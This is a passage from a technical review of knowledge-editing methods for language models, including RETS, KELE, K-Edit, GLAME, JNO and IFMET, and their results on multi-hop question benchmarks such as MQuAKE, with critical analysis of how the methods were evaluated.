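In a separate test on the 3,000-case sample, without chain-of-thought, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model still gave the old answer, which accuracy on the new answer alone doesn't show. In the 786 cases with edits toward the end of the chain, the unedited model gave the old answer 44.3 percent of the time and the edited model 41.9 percent. The new answer went from 7.0 to 6.5 percent, so PMET's edits had little effect on these questions. In the 1,824 cases with edits toward the beginning, the old answer fell from 38.4 to 23.6 percent and the new one rose from 6.0 to 12.1 percent. The 12.1 percent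 is well below the 64.29 percent for two-hop questions, partly because this group includes longer chains and many cases that also require later-hop edits.

Old answers may persist because deeper layers still hold the old fact, but a memorised shortcut from Barcelona to Madrid would have the same effect. Biran and colleagues filtered out prompts that showed signs of such shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts for their internal experiments by whether GPT-J could complete them, which doesn't rule shortcuts out. Their interventions make it likely that the bridge entity contributes to many of these answers, and they designed their method, IFMET, on that basis, adding a second edit in deeper layers.

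## Edits that also cover the relation, the old answer or connected facts, 2024 to 2026

Placing an edit in deeper layers is one way to reach the later steps of a reasoning chain. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups instead changed what an edit contains, by tying it to the relation as well as the subject, suppressing the old answer, or adding facts connected to the edited one. Some also moved the edit to deeper layers, which makes it harder to tell which change produced their gains.

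### Keys that include the relation

If the model computes "Spain" at the last token of the Barcelona question, the vector there also carries information about the rest of the prompt, including the request for a capital. The resulting key may overlap little with the one that ROME or MEMIT recorded at the word "Spain". An edit keyed only to the subject can therefore fail even when the bridge entity is already represented at the edited layer.

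Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, moved the edit to the prompt's last token for a different reason, which was to stop edits from changing other facts about the same subject. For example, when they used ROME to change Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model also changed his club from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua. At "Messi", the model hasn't yet processed the relation, but by the end of the prompt it has processed both the subject and the relation.

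To find where the model processes the relation, they repeated causal tracing with noise added to the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-J, restoring outputs at the last relation token recovered 3.15 percentage points of the answer's probability on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. The test's design accounts for part of this contrast. Noise in words after the subject doesn't change the outputs at the subject's tokens, so there is nothing to restore there. The last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, where any restoration has a strong effect.

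In a second, more informative experiment, Liu and colleagues collected 200 possible answers for each relation, such as languages or religions. They used the logit lens to read the 50 top-ranked words at the prompt's last token after each layer, and calculated what share were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking MLP layers reduced it much more than blocking attention did. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model gathers candidate answers for the relation at this position and then picks one.

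Their method, RETS, edits one MLP layer near the end of this build-up: layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, 18 in GPT-J and 23 in Llama 2 7B. It uses ROME's procedure but takes the key from the prompt's last token. The difficulty is that "is a native speaker of" produces similar keys there for every person. RETS therefore also collects the keys of 20,000 CounterFact prompts about various subjects, stacks them as the columns of a matrix K_r, and penalises any change to the values they return. In ROME's formula, this replaces C with C + K_r K_rᵀ:

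Ŵ = W + Λ((C + K_r K_rᵀ)⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where Λ changes to match. The table shows results for single CounterFact edits to GPT-J, in percent. The last two columns give the share of facts that the edit left unchanged, first for other subjects with the same relation (the usual specificity) and then for the same subject with other relations.

| Method | Efficacy | Rephrased prompts | Other subjects | Other relations |
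|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| PMET, one layer | 99.9 | 98.7 | 79.6 | 55.6 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| RETS without the protected prompts | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |

RETS protects Messi's other facts much better than ROME does, but it does worse on rewordings of the edited fact and on facts about other people. The protected prompts prevent most of the damage to other subjects but make the model's writing less fluent. The fluency score, which drops when a model repeats itself, was 620.5 after ROME, 618.1 after RETS without the protected prompts and 542.4 after RETS with them.

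The keys help explain this trade-off. At the prompt's last token, the average cosine similarity between keys was 0.54 for prompts with the same relation and different subjects, but only 0.39 for different wordings of the same fact. The key there therefore depends heavily on how the prompt is phrased.

Liu and colleagues tested RETS on CounterFact and zsRE, which contain no multi-hop questions. RETS writes to GPT-J at about the depth where removing the bridge entity had its clearest effect, so it might help with later-hop edits. But the low similarity between rewordings suggests that a key recorded from "The capital city of Spain is" may not match the key at the end of the Barcelona question. IFMET also writes at the prompt's last token, but it computes its second edit from two-hop edit prompts.

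### Erasing the old answer

An edit can also take effect without fully displacing the old fact. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, proposed that traces of the old fact survive an edit and pull chains back to the old answer. To measure these traces, they defined a retain score:

RS = (D_o − μ) / σ

Here D_o is the logit of the old object after the direct prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits across the vocabulary. The score is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the old object's logit exceeds the mean. Many scores were between 10 and 15 in unedited GPT-J, and many were still between 5 and 10 after ROME edits. Part of the score doesn't depend on the old fact, because any well-known city should score above average when the prompt asks for a capital.

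Zhang, Fang and colleagues then added up the retain scores of all the edits in each MQuAKE case. After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the old answer more often and the new answer less often in cases with higher totals. This fits the hypothesis, but cases with more edits also tend to have higher totals, and the number of edits is linked to accuracy on both new and old answers. The same pattern could therefore appear even if the surviving traces had no effect. Comparing only cases with the same number of edits would help separate the two explanations.

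Their method, KELE, changes how ROME searches for the new value. It looks for a vector h to add to the MLP output at the subject's last token, and adjusts h to minimise

L = L_erase + L_inject + λL_keep

L_inject, which favours the new object, and L_keep, which limits changes to the subject itself, are the two terms of ROME's search, and λ weights the second. The erasure term is new:

L_erase = max(0, D_o − D_k)

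where D_k is the k-th highest logit. Suppose that the five highest logits are 20 for Hartford, 17 for Madrid, 15 for Barcelona, 14 for Seville and 12 for Lisbon. With k = 5, the penalty is 17 − 12 = 5, and the search lowers Madrid's logit until it no longer exceeds the fifth-highest. Zhang, Fang and colleagues stop there because suppressing the old object any further could damage the model. The search optimises all three terms together, so it ends with a single vector. KELE adds this vector to the original value and puts the result into ROME's formula, which changes the weights once.

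In the main GPT-J experiment, however, k was 1. Taken literally, the formula then gives no penalty, because no logit exceeds the highest one. The researchers also tried k = 0, so they may have counted from zero. Even then, the penalty at k = 1 would disappear once Madrid was no longer the top prediction. The erasure in this experiment was therefore mild at most.

KELE nevertheless did much better than ROME on the 3,000-case MQuAKE sample. The table gives the percentage of questions for which GPT-J produced the new or old answer. The averages cover three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question after worked examples, and chain-of-thought.

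| Model | New, question alone | New, with examples | New, chain-of-thought | New, average | Old, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.91 | 4.58 | 8.92 | 5.47 | 35.22 |
| ROME | 7.54 | 8.69 | 27.46 | 14.56 | 18.40 |
| MEMIT | 3.74 | 5.46 | 18.07 | 9.09 | 27.35 |
| KELE | 13.55 | 15.40 | 43.18 | 24.04 | 13.00 |

The gain was smaller in GPT-2 XL, where the average for new answers rose from 10.32 percent with ROME to 12.04 percent with KELE.

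In GPT-J, the share of questions that got the new answer was 9.5 points higher after KELE than after ROME, while the share that got the old answer was only 5.4 points lower. At least four points of the gain must therefore come from questions to which the ROME-edited model gave neither answer. Such questions made up about two thirds of the total after ROME and 63 percent after KELE. Old answers persist, as experiments with ROME edits in several layers also found in January 2026, but they account for a minority of the failures to give the new answer.

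KELE's advantage over ROME may come partly from editing a deeper layer. On MQuAKE, KELE edited layer 12 of GPT-J, while ROME kept its default, layer 5. If k = 0 switches the penalty off, the tests with different values of k are a fairer comparison because the layer stays the same. The model gave the new answer most often at k = 1, which suggests that erasure itself helps somewhat. The figures in the table, however, combine the effects of erasure and the change of layer.

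KELE's specificity on CounterFact was 76.39 percent in GPT-J, compared with 78.89 percent for ROME. Zhang, Fang and colleagues edited layer 5 with k = 5 for that test, so the small loss doesn't measure how the layer-12 edits affected neighbouring facts.

### Adding the facts that follow from an edit

If Hartford becomes the capital of Spain, then the mayor of Spain's capital changes too. In a knowledge graph such as Wikidata, which stores facts as triples, changing one triple automatically changes every chain that passes through it. Two methods use such a graph to include these consequences in an edit.

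*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) writes an edit's consequences into the model as further edits. It first applies the original edit with MEMIT, then looks up facts about the new object and turns each into a prompt that refers to that object only through the edited fact. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak prime minister of the United Kingdom, K-Edit adds an edit that completes "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". MEMIT writes this second edit at "Minister" rather than "Kingdom", so its key can reflect both the subject and the relation.

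The prompts are easy to produce in bulk. K-Edit uses only two templates per relation, one for a phrase such as "the spouse of X" and one for an unfinished sentence, and it can nest the phrases to make chains of any length. Fifty relations therefore require 100 templates, whereas writing one for every possible pair of relations could require 2,500.

GLAME, from *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), instead combines the connected facts into a single edit. For our example, it would start from Hartford in Wikidata and sample up to 40 of its neighbours, such as Connecticut. This gives chains of two facts, the edited fact and one that follows from it. GLAME then runs each entity and relation name through GPT-J and takes a vector for it from an early layer.

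A small graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, then combines these vectors. In each round, it updates the vector z_s of an entity s by

z_s′ = ReLU(Σ W₁(z_o + z_r) + W₂z_s)

where the sum runs over the entity's neighbours o and the relations r that link them to it. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the first round, information moves from Connecticut to Hartford, and in the second it moves from Hartford to Spain. GLAME adds Spain's final vector to the MLP output at "Spain" to obtain the new value, which it writes into layer 5 of GPT-J with ROME's formula.

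GLAME trains the matrices W₁ and W₂ anew for every edit. It uses ROME's objective, which has no term that rewards predicting "Connecticut" or any other neighbour. Many values could produce "Hartford", and the graph only influences which of them the search finds. GLAME therefore uses the connected facts much less directly than K-Edit does.

GLAME's gains over ROME are correspondingly modest. Zhang, Ye and colleagues used CounterFactPlus, a set of 1,031 edits with questions that go one fact beyond the edit. GPT-J answered 29.67 percent of the questions correctly after ROME and 33.04 percent after GLAME. Specificity rose from 79.00 to 81.39 percent, and an edit took about seven seconds instead of five. They removed the answers to the test questions from the graph so GLAME couldn't copy them. When they ignored the graph's links and used only the entities' vectors, accuracy was 30.45 percent,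 so most of the gain depends on the links.

They also tried inserting the connected facts as ordinary edits, for example "Spike Hughes originates from Washington, capital of United States of America". With ROME, this reduced efficacy in GPT-J from 100 to 68.9 percent and accuracy on CounterFactPlus to 13.68 percent. MEMIT did worse. These edits all share the subject Spike Hughes, so they assign conflicting values to nearly the same key. K-Edit may avoid this problem because it writes its additional edits at the end of a longer phrase.

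K-Edit raised GPT-J's score on MQuAKE from 8.1 percent with MEMIT to 14.5 percent, and Falcon-7B's from 5.9 to 11.1 percent. Some of this gain is memorisation, because the additional edits can contain the exact link that a question tests. When Markowitz and colleagues left those links out, GPT-J still scored 11.5 percent, so about half of its gain remained. They suggest that the additional edits improve how the model represents the original one.

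The chain-of-thought results, split by chain length, support the distinction between memorisation and a more general improvement. On two-hop questions, 6.0 points of K-Edit's gain over MEMIT on GPT-J depended on including the tested links and 1.9 points did not. On three-hop questions, the figures were 0.3 and 5.2. Over all lengths, however, K-Edit scored 17.0 percent with chain-of-thought, slightly below ROME's 18.1 percent. When Markowitz and colleagues made one CounterFact edit at a time, K-Edit lost little compared with MEMIT. Its specificity was 80.8 percent against MEMIT's 81.7, a difference within the margin of error, and its score on rephrased prompts was 91.6 percent against 95.2.

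Both methods work outward from the new object, which suits first-hop edits such as the one behind the question about the mayor of Spain's capital. The Barcelona question starts at Barcelona and reaches the edited fact through Spain, and neither method adds anything that links Barcelona to Hartford. Adding such links for every entity that leads to Spain would mean including its cities, companies, football clubs and much else.

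### Facts that should change and facts that should stay

Spreading an edit to connected facts risks changing facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in GPT-J for five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and GLAME. On average, the edits correctly changed 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed, but corrupted 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. GLAME did best on both measures, correctly changing 68.2 percent and corrupting 54.5 percent.

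Their method, JNO, plans all these facts together. For an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump, logical rules drawn from Wikidata identify facts that should change, such as the first lady. A second list contains facts that should stay, such as the capital and the currency. JNO then searches for the values v_i of the edited fact and all the facts that should change, minimising

Σ −log P(o_i\* | v_i) + α Σ (1 + d_i)‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + β Σ s_ij‖v_i − v_j‖²

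The first sum rewards values that make the model predict each new object o_i\*. The second limits how far each value moves from the one the layer currently returns. The limit is stricter when d_i is high, meaning that the fact's key has nearly the same direction as the key of a fact that should stay unchanged.

The third sum penalizes very different values for facts with similar keys, using a weight s_ij that grows as the keys get closer. A single matrix has to produce all the values, and it can separate similar keys only by stretching the small difference between them. For example, if the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) must return values 2 units apart, the matrix has to stretch their difference of 0.1 by a factor of 20. It then also stretches every other key's component in that direction.

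Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned values still predict their objects. It skips the edit if the main fact or more than one connected fact fails this check. It writes the remaining edits with the update rule of AlphaEdit, which allows changes only in directions that leave a sample of old keys unaffected.

On RippleEdits, JNO scored 58.2 percent with LLaMA 3 8B on the two compositional criteria combined, compared with 49.3 percent for the best competing method and 38.9 percent for MEMIT. The combined score doesn't show whether later-hop edits improved as much as first-hop ones. JNO's success rate on the edits themselves was lower than AlphaEdit's, at 96.2 percent compared with 99.2 percent, partly because JNO skipped 31 of the 839 requests.

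All the methods received the same connected facts, so access to more information can't explain JNO's lead. Another experiment used MEMIT's update rule throughout. Editing the requested fact alone scored 39.1 percent on the compositional criteria. Adding the facts on both lists as plain edits raised this to 43.9 percent, and JNO's joint planning with the same facts raised it to 55.8 percent. Extending the list to facts two hops away added only another half point and increased the time per edit from 6.3 to 10.5 seconds.

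Skipping edits also helped more than the small number of skipped edits would suggest. Without this check, the main version of JNO scored 52.5 percent instead of 58.2. A skipped edit cannot improve the answers that depend on it, but Huang and colleagues applied the edits in successive batches, so leaving out a bad edit could keep it from damaging others.

### Probability comparison and generated answers

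Huang and colleagues also tested JNO on MQuAKE, with LLaMA 3 8B and 200 cases from the corrected sample. JNO scored 37.2 percent, ahead of GLAME at 34.0 and MEMIT at 27.7. These scores are much higher than those for KELE and K-Edit, but the test was easier. Following the GLAME paper, it used CounterFact's efficacy criterion, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

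Suppose that after the Barcelona question a model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 30 percent, "Hartford" 2 percent and "Madrid" 1 percent. Under probability comparison, this counts as correct because "Hartford" is more likely than "Madrid". If the model generates an answer, it will most likely write "Barcelona" and fail. A model that ranks "Hartford" first always passes the comparison, since it also ranks "Hartford" above "Madrid", but a model can pass without producing the right answer. An edit can also pass by only making the old answer less likely.

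The difference is large in practice. The table gives MQuAKE scores for new answers as percentages. KELE's scores are for the question alone, and K-Edit's are without chain-of-thought.

| Redesigned method | Language model | Scoring | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Redesigned method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELE | GPT-J | Generated answer | 2.9 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 13.6 |
| K-Edit | GPT-J | Generated answer | – | 7.6 | 8.1 | 14.5 |
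| GLAME | GPT-J | Probability comparison | 16.8 | 33.2 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| JNO | LLaMA 3 8B | Probability comparison | – | – | 27.7 | 37.2 |

ROME's score in GPT-J is more than four times as high under probability comparison. Even without an edit, GPT-J preferred the new answer in 16.8 percent of questions, presumably because some names are more probable than others whatever the question. GLAME's two-point lead over ROME is therefore little evidence of how often a user would receive the right answer.

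On MQuAKE, unlike on RippleEdits, JNO didn't have to work out which other facts should change. Most MQuAKE cases with several edits need all of them to reach the recorded answer, so Huang and colleagues gave every method the other edits in the chain. This made the comparison fair, but it means the test measures only how well JNO writes a known set of facts together. JNO's lead of 3.2 points over GLAME also corresponds to only about six of the 200 cases.

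Scores for generated answers can also vary with the prompt. With chain-of-thought, ROME scored 27.5 percent in the KELE experiments but 18.1 percent in the results that Markowitz and colleagues used. This 9.4-point gap is larger than many of the gains from redesigning the edit. Without chain-of-thought, GPT-J gave the new answer to at most 15.4 percent of MQuAKE questions after editing with KELE or K-Edit.

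## IFMET, a second edit in deeper layers at the last token, 2024 to 2025

Ordinary edits never reach the layers where GPT-J seems to look up the later facts of a chain, so Zhang and colleagues designed IFMET (Interpretability-Guided Furtherance Model Editing in a Transformer) to write the new fact there as well. IFMET edits every fact twice, once in early layers for questions that name the subject, and once in deeper layers for questions in which the subject is a bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues first described the method in October 2024. By February 2025 they had added a second model, LLaMA 2 7B, and experiments that remove one part of the method at a time. They published the paper in July 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

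### The two edits

The first edit is an ordinary PMET edit. In the Spanish example, it takes the prompt "The capital city of Spain is", searches for a value that makes GPT-J answer "Hartford", and writes that value into layers 3 to 8 at the subject's last token.

The second edit needs a prompt that requires the model to infer "Spain". IFMET builds this two-hop edit prompt by looking for a triple whose object is Spain, such as (Barcelona, country, Spain), and putting it in front of the edited fact. The resulting prompt is "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". IFMET then runs PMET again with the same target, "Hartford", but edits layers 16 to 20 at the prompt's last token. Those are roughly the layers where removing the bridge entity had lowered the probability of the answer.

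The Barcelona sentence, our test question until now, therefore becomes part of the edit. A fair test needs a question that refers to Spain in a different way. MQuAKE has one for this edit: "What is the capital city of the country where Manuel Almunia holds citizenship?"

For a batch of edits, the whole procedure has four steps:

1. For each edit, search for a new value with the direct prompt.
2. Change layers 3 to 8 so that they return all these values.
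3. For each edit, build two-hop edit prompts and search for new values with them.
4. Change layers 16 to 20 so that they return the values from step 3.

### Finding facts that lead to Spain

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,615 subjects from MQuAKE and queried Wikidata for facts whose object is one of these subjects. They accepted only relations that also occur in MQuAKE and limited each query to 50 results. They then showed the language model a few example questions with answers, asked it about each retrieved fact, and dropped the facts it got wrong. For each edited case, they kept at most three facts per relation. For Spain, this might leave a few cities, linked by the relation "country", and a few people, linked by citizenship.

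The check on the model's knowledge matters for the edit itself. If GPT-J doesn't know that Barcelona is in Spain, it won't represent Spain at the end of the prompt. The second edit would then attach "Hartford" to whatever the model represents there instead.

### The objective

Both edits consist of a search and a weight update. The search starts from the value that the model currently produces and adds a vector δ, which gradient descent adjusts to minimise

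L(δ) = φ · (1/P) Σ −log P(o\* | x_j + T) + μ · KL(p_edited ‖ p_original)

Here T is the edit prompt, o\* is the new object and x_j is one of P different beginnings placed before the prompt. The two terms serve the same purposes as in ROME's search, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far predictions after "Spain is a" have drifted. The value of μ lies between 0 and 1, and the weight φ starts at 1. Once the search has made the new object as probable as it can, φ drops to 0.1, so that staying close to the original predictions counts for more. The search stops when the divergence falls below 0.01, or after 30 steps.

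The weight update then follows the formula used in both PMET and MEMIT, with the old associations given a weight of 6,000 for GPT-J. The second edit differs from the first only in its prompts, token position and layers.

### How an edit through Barcelona can reach Almunia

At the end of the Barcelona prompt, the key that enters layer 16 reflects all the information the model has accumulated at that position. Ideally this is mostly Spain and the request for its capital, but it also includes traces of Barcelona and the prompt's wording. The Almunia question produces a somewhat different key, so the edit applies only part of the shift toward "Hartford" to it.

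A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Suppose that the old keys have no preferred direction, that all keys have length 1, and that the update fits the new values exactly. Suppose also that any two prompts asking for the capital of Spain through different bridges have keys with cosine similarity q. If IFMET uses n such prompts, a new question of the same kind receives this share of the shift:

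nq / (1 + (n − 1)q)

With q = 0.64, the share is 64 percent for one edit prompt and 84 percent for three. More prompts help because the update can depend more on what the prompts have in common and less on details specific to Barcelona.

Additional edit prompts can also increase the damage to other facts. "The capital city of the country where Lyon is located is" should still lead to Paris, but it resembles the edit prompts because its answer is also a capital. If its key has a similarity of 0.36 with each of the edit keys, it receives 36 percent of the shift after one edit prompt and 47 percent after three. Whether the model still answers "Paris" then depends on how strongly its other layers promote that answer. RETS damaged facts about other subjects in this way until Liu and colleagues added protected prompts. IFMET's only protection against this is the general sample of old keys.

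### Results on GPT-J by position of the edit

Zhang and colleagues compared IFMET with PMET on the 3,000-case MQuAKE sample, applying one case's edits at a time. They grouped the cases by whether the edits fell near the beginning, middle or end of the chain. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-J produced the new answer and, in the last column, the old one.

| Model | New, all cases | New, beginning (1,824) | New, middle (390) | New, end (786) | Old, all cases |
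|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.70 | 6.03 | 16.92 | 7.00 | 39.63 |
| PMET | 11.17 | 12.13 | 16.09 | 6.52 | 29.95 |
| IFMET | 23.04 | 20.24 | 15.28 | 33.38 | 23.08 |
| Unedited, chain-of-thought | 6.83 | 5.92 | 9.23 | 7.76 | 42.83 |
| PMET, chain-of-thought | 17.04 | 19.84 | 14.32 | 11.91 | 29.35 |
| IFMET, chain-of-thought | 31.01 | 31.69 | 19.49 | 35.15 | 21.62 |

IFMET produced its largest gain in the cases it was meant to improve, those with edits toward the end. Without chain-of-thought, the new answer appeared in about 51 of these 786 cases after PMET and in about 262 after IFMET. The share of old answers in this group fell from 41.85 to 24.25 percent, although PMET had barely changed it. These cases make up about a quarter of the sample but account for almost 60 percent of IFMET's overall gain.

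The cases with edits toward the beginning also improved, from 12.13 to 20.24 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean that the deeper edit helps first-hop edits, because the group also includes some later-hop edits. For example, Zhang and colleagues count a three-hop case with edits to the first and second facts as "beginning".

In the middle group, without chain-of-thought, IFMET produced the new answer in 15.28 percent of cases and PMET in 16.09 percent, a difference of about three cases out of 390. The unedited model already gave that answer in 16.92 percent of cases, and the share of old answers stayed between 34 and 36 percent throughout. Neither method therefore had a visible effect on these questions, although Zhang and colleagues write that IFMET improves results at all three positions.

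IFMET's design may explain this. In a question about the mayor of the capital of the country where Barcelona is located, the edited fact is in the middle of the chain, and the model has to use "Hartford" to find a mayor. IFMET's second edit trains layers 16 to 20 to push "Hartford" toward the output when a prompt ends by asking for a capital. This prompt asks for a mayor, so its key may not match. Even if it does, GPT-J has only a few layers left to look up the mayor of Hartford. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the chain-of-thought results. There, writing out the steps separates the two lookups, and IFMET leads PMET by 5 points in the middle group.

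For edits toward the end, chain-of-thought raised IFMET's score by less than 2 points, which suggests that the edited model could already apply most of these edits without writing out the steps. PMET reached only 11.91 percent with chain-of-thought, and the model still gave the old answer in 43.22 percent of the cases. This result is more puzzling, because writing out "Spain" should make the last step nearly a direct question. Reaching the right layers is therefore probably not the only difficulty. The worked examples and the written reasoning also change the context in which the model has to recall the edited fact, and the early edit may not work in the new context.

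### Longer chains and more edits

Zhang and colleagues also break down the chain-of-thought scores by number of hops and number of edits. All figures are percentages of cases where the model gives the new answer.

| Method | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 26.65 | 12.76 | 11.70 | 22.63 | 16.74 | 11.19 | 7.84 |
| IFMET | 44.06 | 23.58 | 25.40 | 30.26 | 35.21 | 24.30 | 31.72 |

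PMET's scores fall with every additional edit, as ROME's and MEMIT's do, but IFMET's score for four edits is slightly higher than its score for one. A four-edit chain contains three later-hop edits, so the second stage has more chances to help. The chain's final fact is also always edited, which matters because IFMET's deep edits push the new object directly toward the output.

Putting the new fact in GPT-J's prompt still works much better than either method, scoring more than twice as high as IFMET on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions.

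Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for continuing to edit weights. The first is that methods that retrieve stored facts need longer prompts, which take more computation, and depend on finding the right facts as the store grows. The second is that researchers can use editing to test ideas about how a model uses its own knowledge.

### Many cases at once

IFMET's lead shrinks when the model holds edits from many cases at once. The next table shows multi-hop accuracy on GPT-J without chain-of-thought for the two editing methods and, for comparison, MeLLo, which stores the edited facts outside the model.

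| Method | 1 case | 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 11.17 | 11.13 | 11.70 |
| IFMET | 23.04 | 18.80 | 16.07 |
| MeLLo | 20.3 | 11.0 | 10.2 |

Part of IFMET's decline may come from conflicts between MQuAKE's cases, which invalidate about a third of the recorded answers in the largest batch. A loss of that size would lower IFMET's score from 23.0 to 15.4 percent, close to the 16.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues observed. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) uses a 2,002-case version of the benchmark that leaves out the conflicting cases and would therefore test large batches more fairly.

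PMET faced the same conflicts, but its score didn't fall. This may be because GPT-J would have given many of PMET's correct answers without any edit, but IFMET's drop could also have another cause. MQuAKE uses few relations, so a batch of 3,000 cases contains many edits to capitals, citizenships and official languages. If the keys at the prompt's last token depend heavily on the relation, the deeper layers have to return many different values for similar keys.

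### Removing one part at a time

The ablation experiments test which parts of IFMET are necessary. The table shows the results, in percent, for LLaMA 2 7B on a subset of the 3,000 cases. Except in the second column, the figures come from editing one case at a time.

| Version | Multi-hop | Multi-hop, 100 cases at once | Efficacy | Rephrased prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 16.38 | 15.50 | 87.77 | 60.92 | 73.41 |
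| IFMET | 28.38 | 27.29 | 99.78 | 75.00 | 65.50 |
| No first edit | 25.76 | 24.67 | 56.55 | 39.08 | 62.18 |
| Direct prompts in the second edit | 19.43 | 15.07 | 98.68 | 69.00 | 70.35 |
| Second edit not at the last token | 15.72 | 13.97 | 88.86 | 61.90 | 73.03 |
| Second edit in early layers | 15.28 | 15.94 | 96.72 | 66.99 | 65.61 |

The percentages are consistent with a subset of 458 cases, of which IFMET solved 130 and PMET 75. A difference of one or two points is therefore fewer than ten cases and means little, but the main differences are much larger.

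Without the first edit, the model kept most of its multi-hop accuracy but answered only 56.55 percent of direct questions correctly. So the deeper edit alone produces most of the multi-hop gain, while direct questions depend on the early layers. The deeper edit alone still changed more than half of the direct answers, which suggests that "The capital city of Spain is" and the two-hop prompts lead to partly similar keys at their last tokens.

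When Zhang and colleagues kept the deeper layers but used the direct prompt for the second edit, multi-hop accuracy was only 3 points above PMET's for single cases, and slightly below it for 100 cases. The edit therefore needs both deeper layers and a key from a prompt in which the model has worked out the subject itself. This makes it less likely that RETS, which uses direct prompts, would help with later-hop edits.

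The position of the second edit matters just as much. When it was made anywhere but the prompt's last token, it had little effect, and all five measures were close to PMET's.

Two-hop prompts were equally ineffective in the early layers, where multi-hop accuracy was 15.28 percent. Their effect therefore depends on which layers IFMET edits with them, so the gain cannot come only from IFMET giving the model more prompts than PMET does. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in ablations on GPT-J.

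### Effects on neighbouring facts

IFMET improves answers to direct questions as well as chained ones. On LLaMA 2, efficacy rose by 12 points and the score on rephrased prompts by 14. Specificity, the share of neighbouring facts left unchanged, fell from 73.41 percent with PMET alone to 65.50 percent with IFMET on LLaMA 2, and from 78.60 to 69.87 percent on GPT-J. These losses are larger than those reported for KELE or K-Edit, though Zhang and colleagues call the decrease slight.

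The ablations suggest that IFMET's two-hop prompts reduce specificity more than its deeper layers do. When cases were edited one at a time, using direct prompts in the deeper layers lowered specificity by 3.1 points relative to PMET. Using two-hop prompts in the early layers lowered it by 7.8 points, nearly as much as full IFMET, without improving multi-hop accuracy. With 100 cases edited at once, the two variants lowered specificity by only 0.8 and 3.2 points, compared with 7.2 for full IFMET.

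This loss also affects how to read the multi-hop scores. Suppose the second edit made GPT-J answer "Hartford" to any two-hop question about a capital, whether the bridge entity was Spain or France. The Almunia question would then count as correct even if the model had never identified Spain. About two thirds of the neighbouring facts remain intact, which is evidence against such indiscriminate edits for direct questions. But Zhang and colleagues' measures don't include two-hop questions about other countries, where spillover from two-hop prompts would be most likely. Asking for the capital of the country where Lyon is would show how much of the gain depends on Spain.

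### Time per edit

The second stage also makes editing slower. In the paper's table, the average time per case for GPT-J is 4.5 seconds with MEMIT, 5.0 with PMET and 9.7 with IFMET, so IFMET takes almost twice as long as PMET. The factor given in the text is 2.5. For LLaMA 2, the table lists 2.0 seconds for PMET and 3.4 for IFMET, a factor of 1.7, but the factor in the text is 1.5. By either set of figures, IFMET is fast enough for occasional edits. Zhang and colleagues say the timings cover the optimisation and the weight updates. A user would also have to query Wikidata and check the retrieved facts against the model, but could store the results for later edits to the same subject.

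### An outside test on newer models

For *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) reimplemented IFMET because the original code wasn't public, and tested it on LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives multi-hop accuracy on the original counterfactual sample, the corrected sample (V2) and MQuAKE-T, the part of MQuAKE based on real changes.

| Method | LLaMA 3, original | LLaMA 3, V2 | LLaMA 3, MQuAKE-T | Qwen 2.5, original | Qwen 2.5, V2 | Qwen 2.5, MQuAKE-T |
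|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17.6 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 18.5 |
| IFMET | 23.2 | 36.5 | 46.1 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 52.8 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 57.1 | 81.4 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 87.8 |

IFMET beat ROME and MEMIT in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on GPT-J or on one group's code. On LLaMA 3, IFMET's scores on the two counterfactual samples differ by 13 points. This is hard to explain, since the other methods score about the same on both samples, as does IFMET on Qwen. On the original sample, IFMET's scores are close to the 23.04 percent it reached on GPT-J.

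The gains are largest on MQuAKE-T, whose structure favours IFMET because every case has a single edit and 1,421 of the 1,868 cases have only two hops, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*. A two-hop edit prompt closely resembles a two-hop question whose second fact has changed. Yao and colleagues report that IFMET struggles with four-hop questions and attribute this to its design for two hops.

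Even with IFMET, the models could state far more edited facts separately than they could use in multi-hop questions. On the original sample, LLaMA 3 got 81.9 percent of the individual steps right, but only 23.2 percent of the full questions.

### Do the edit prompts contain the test questions?

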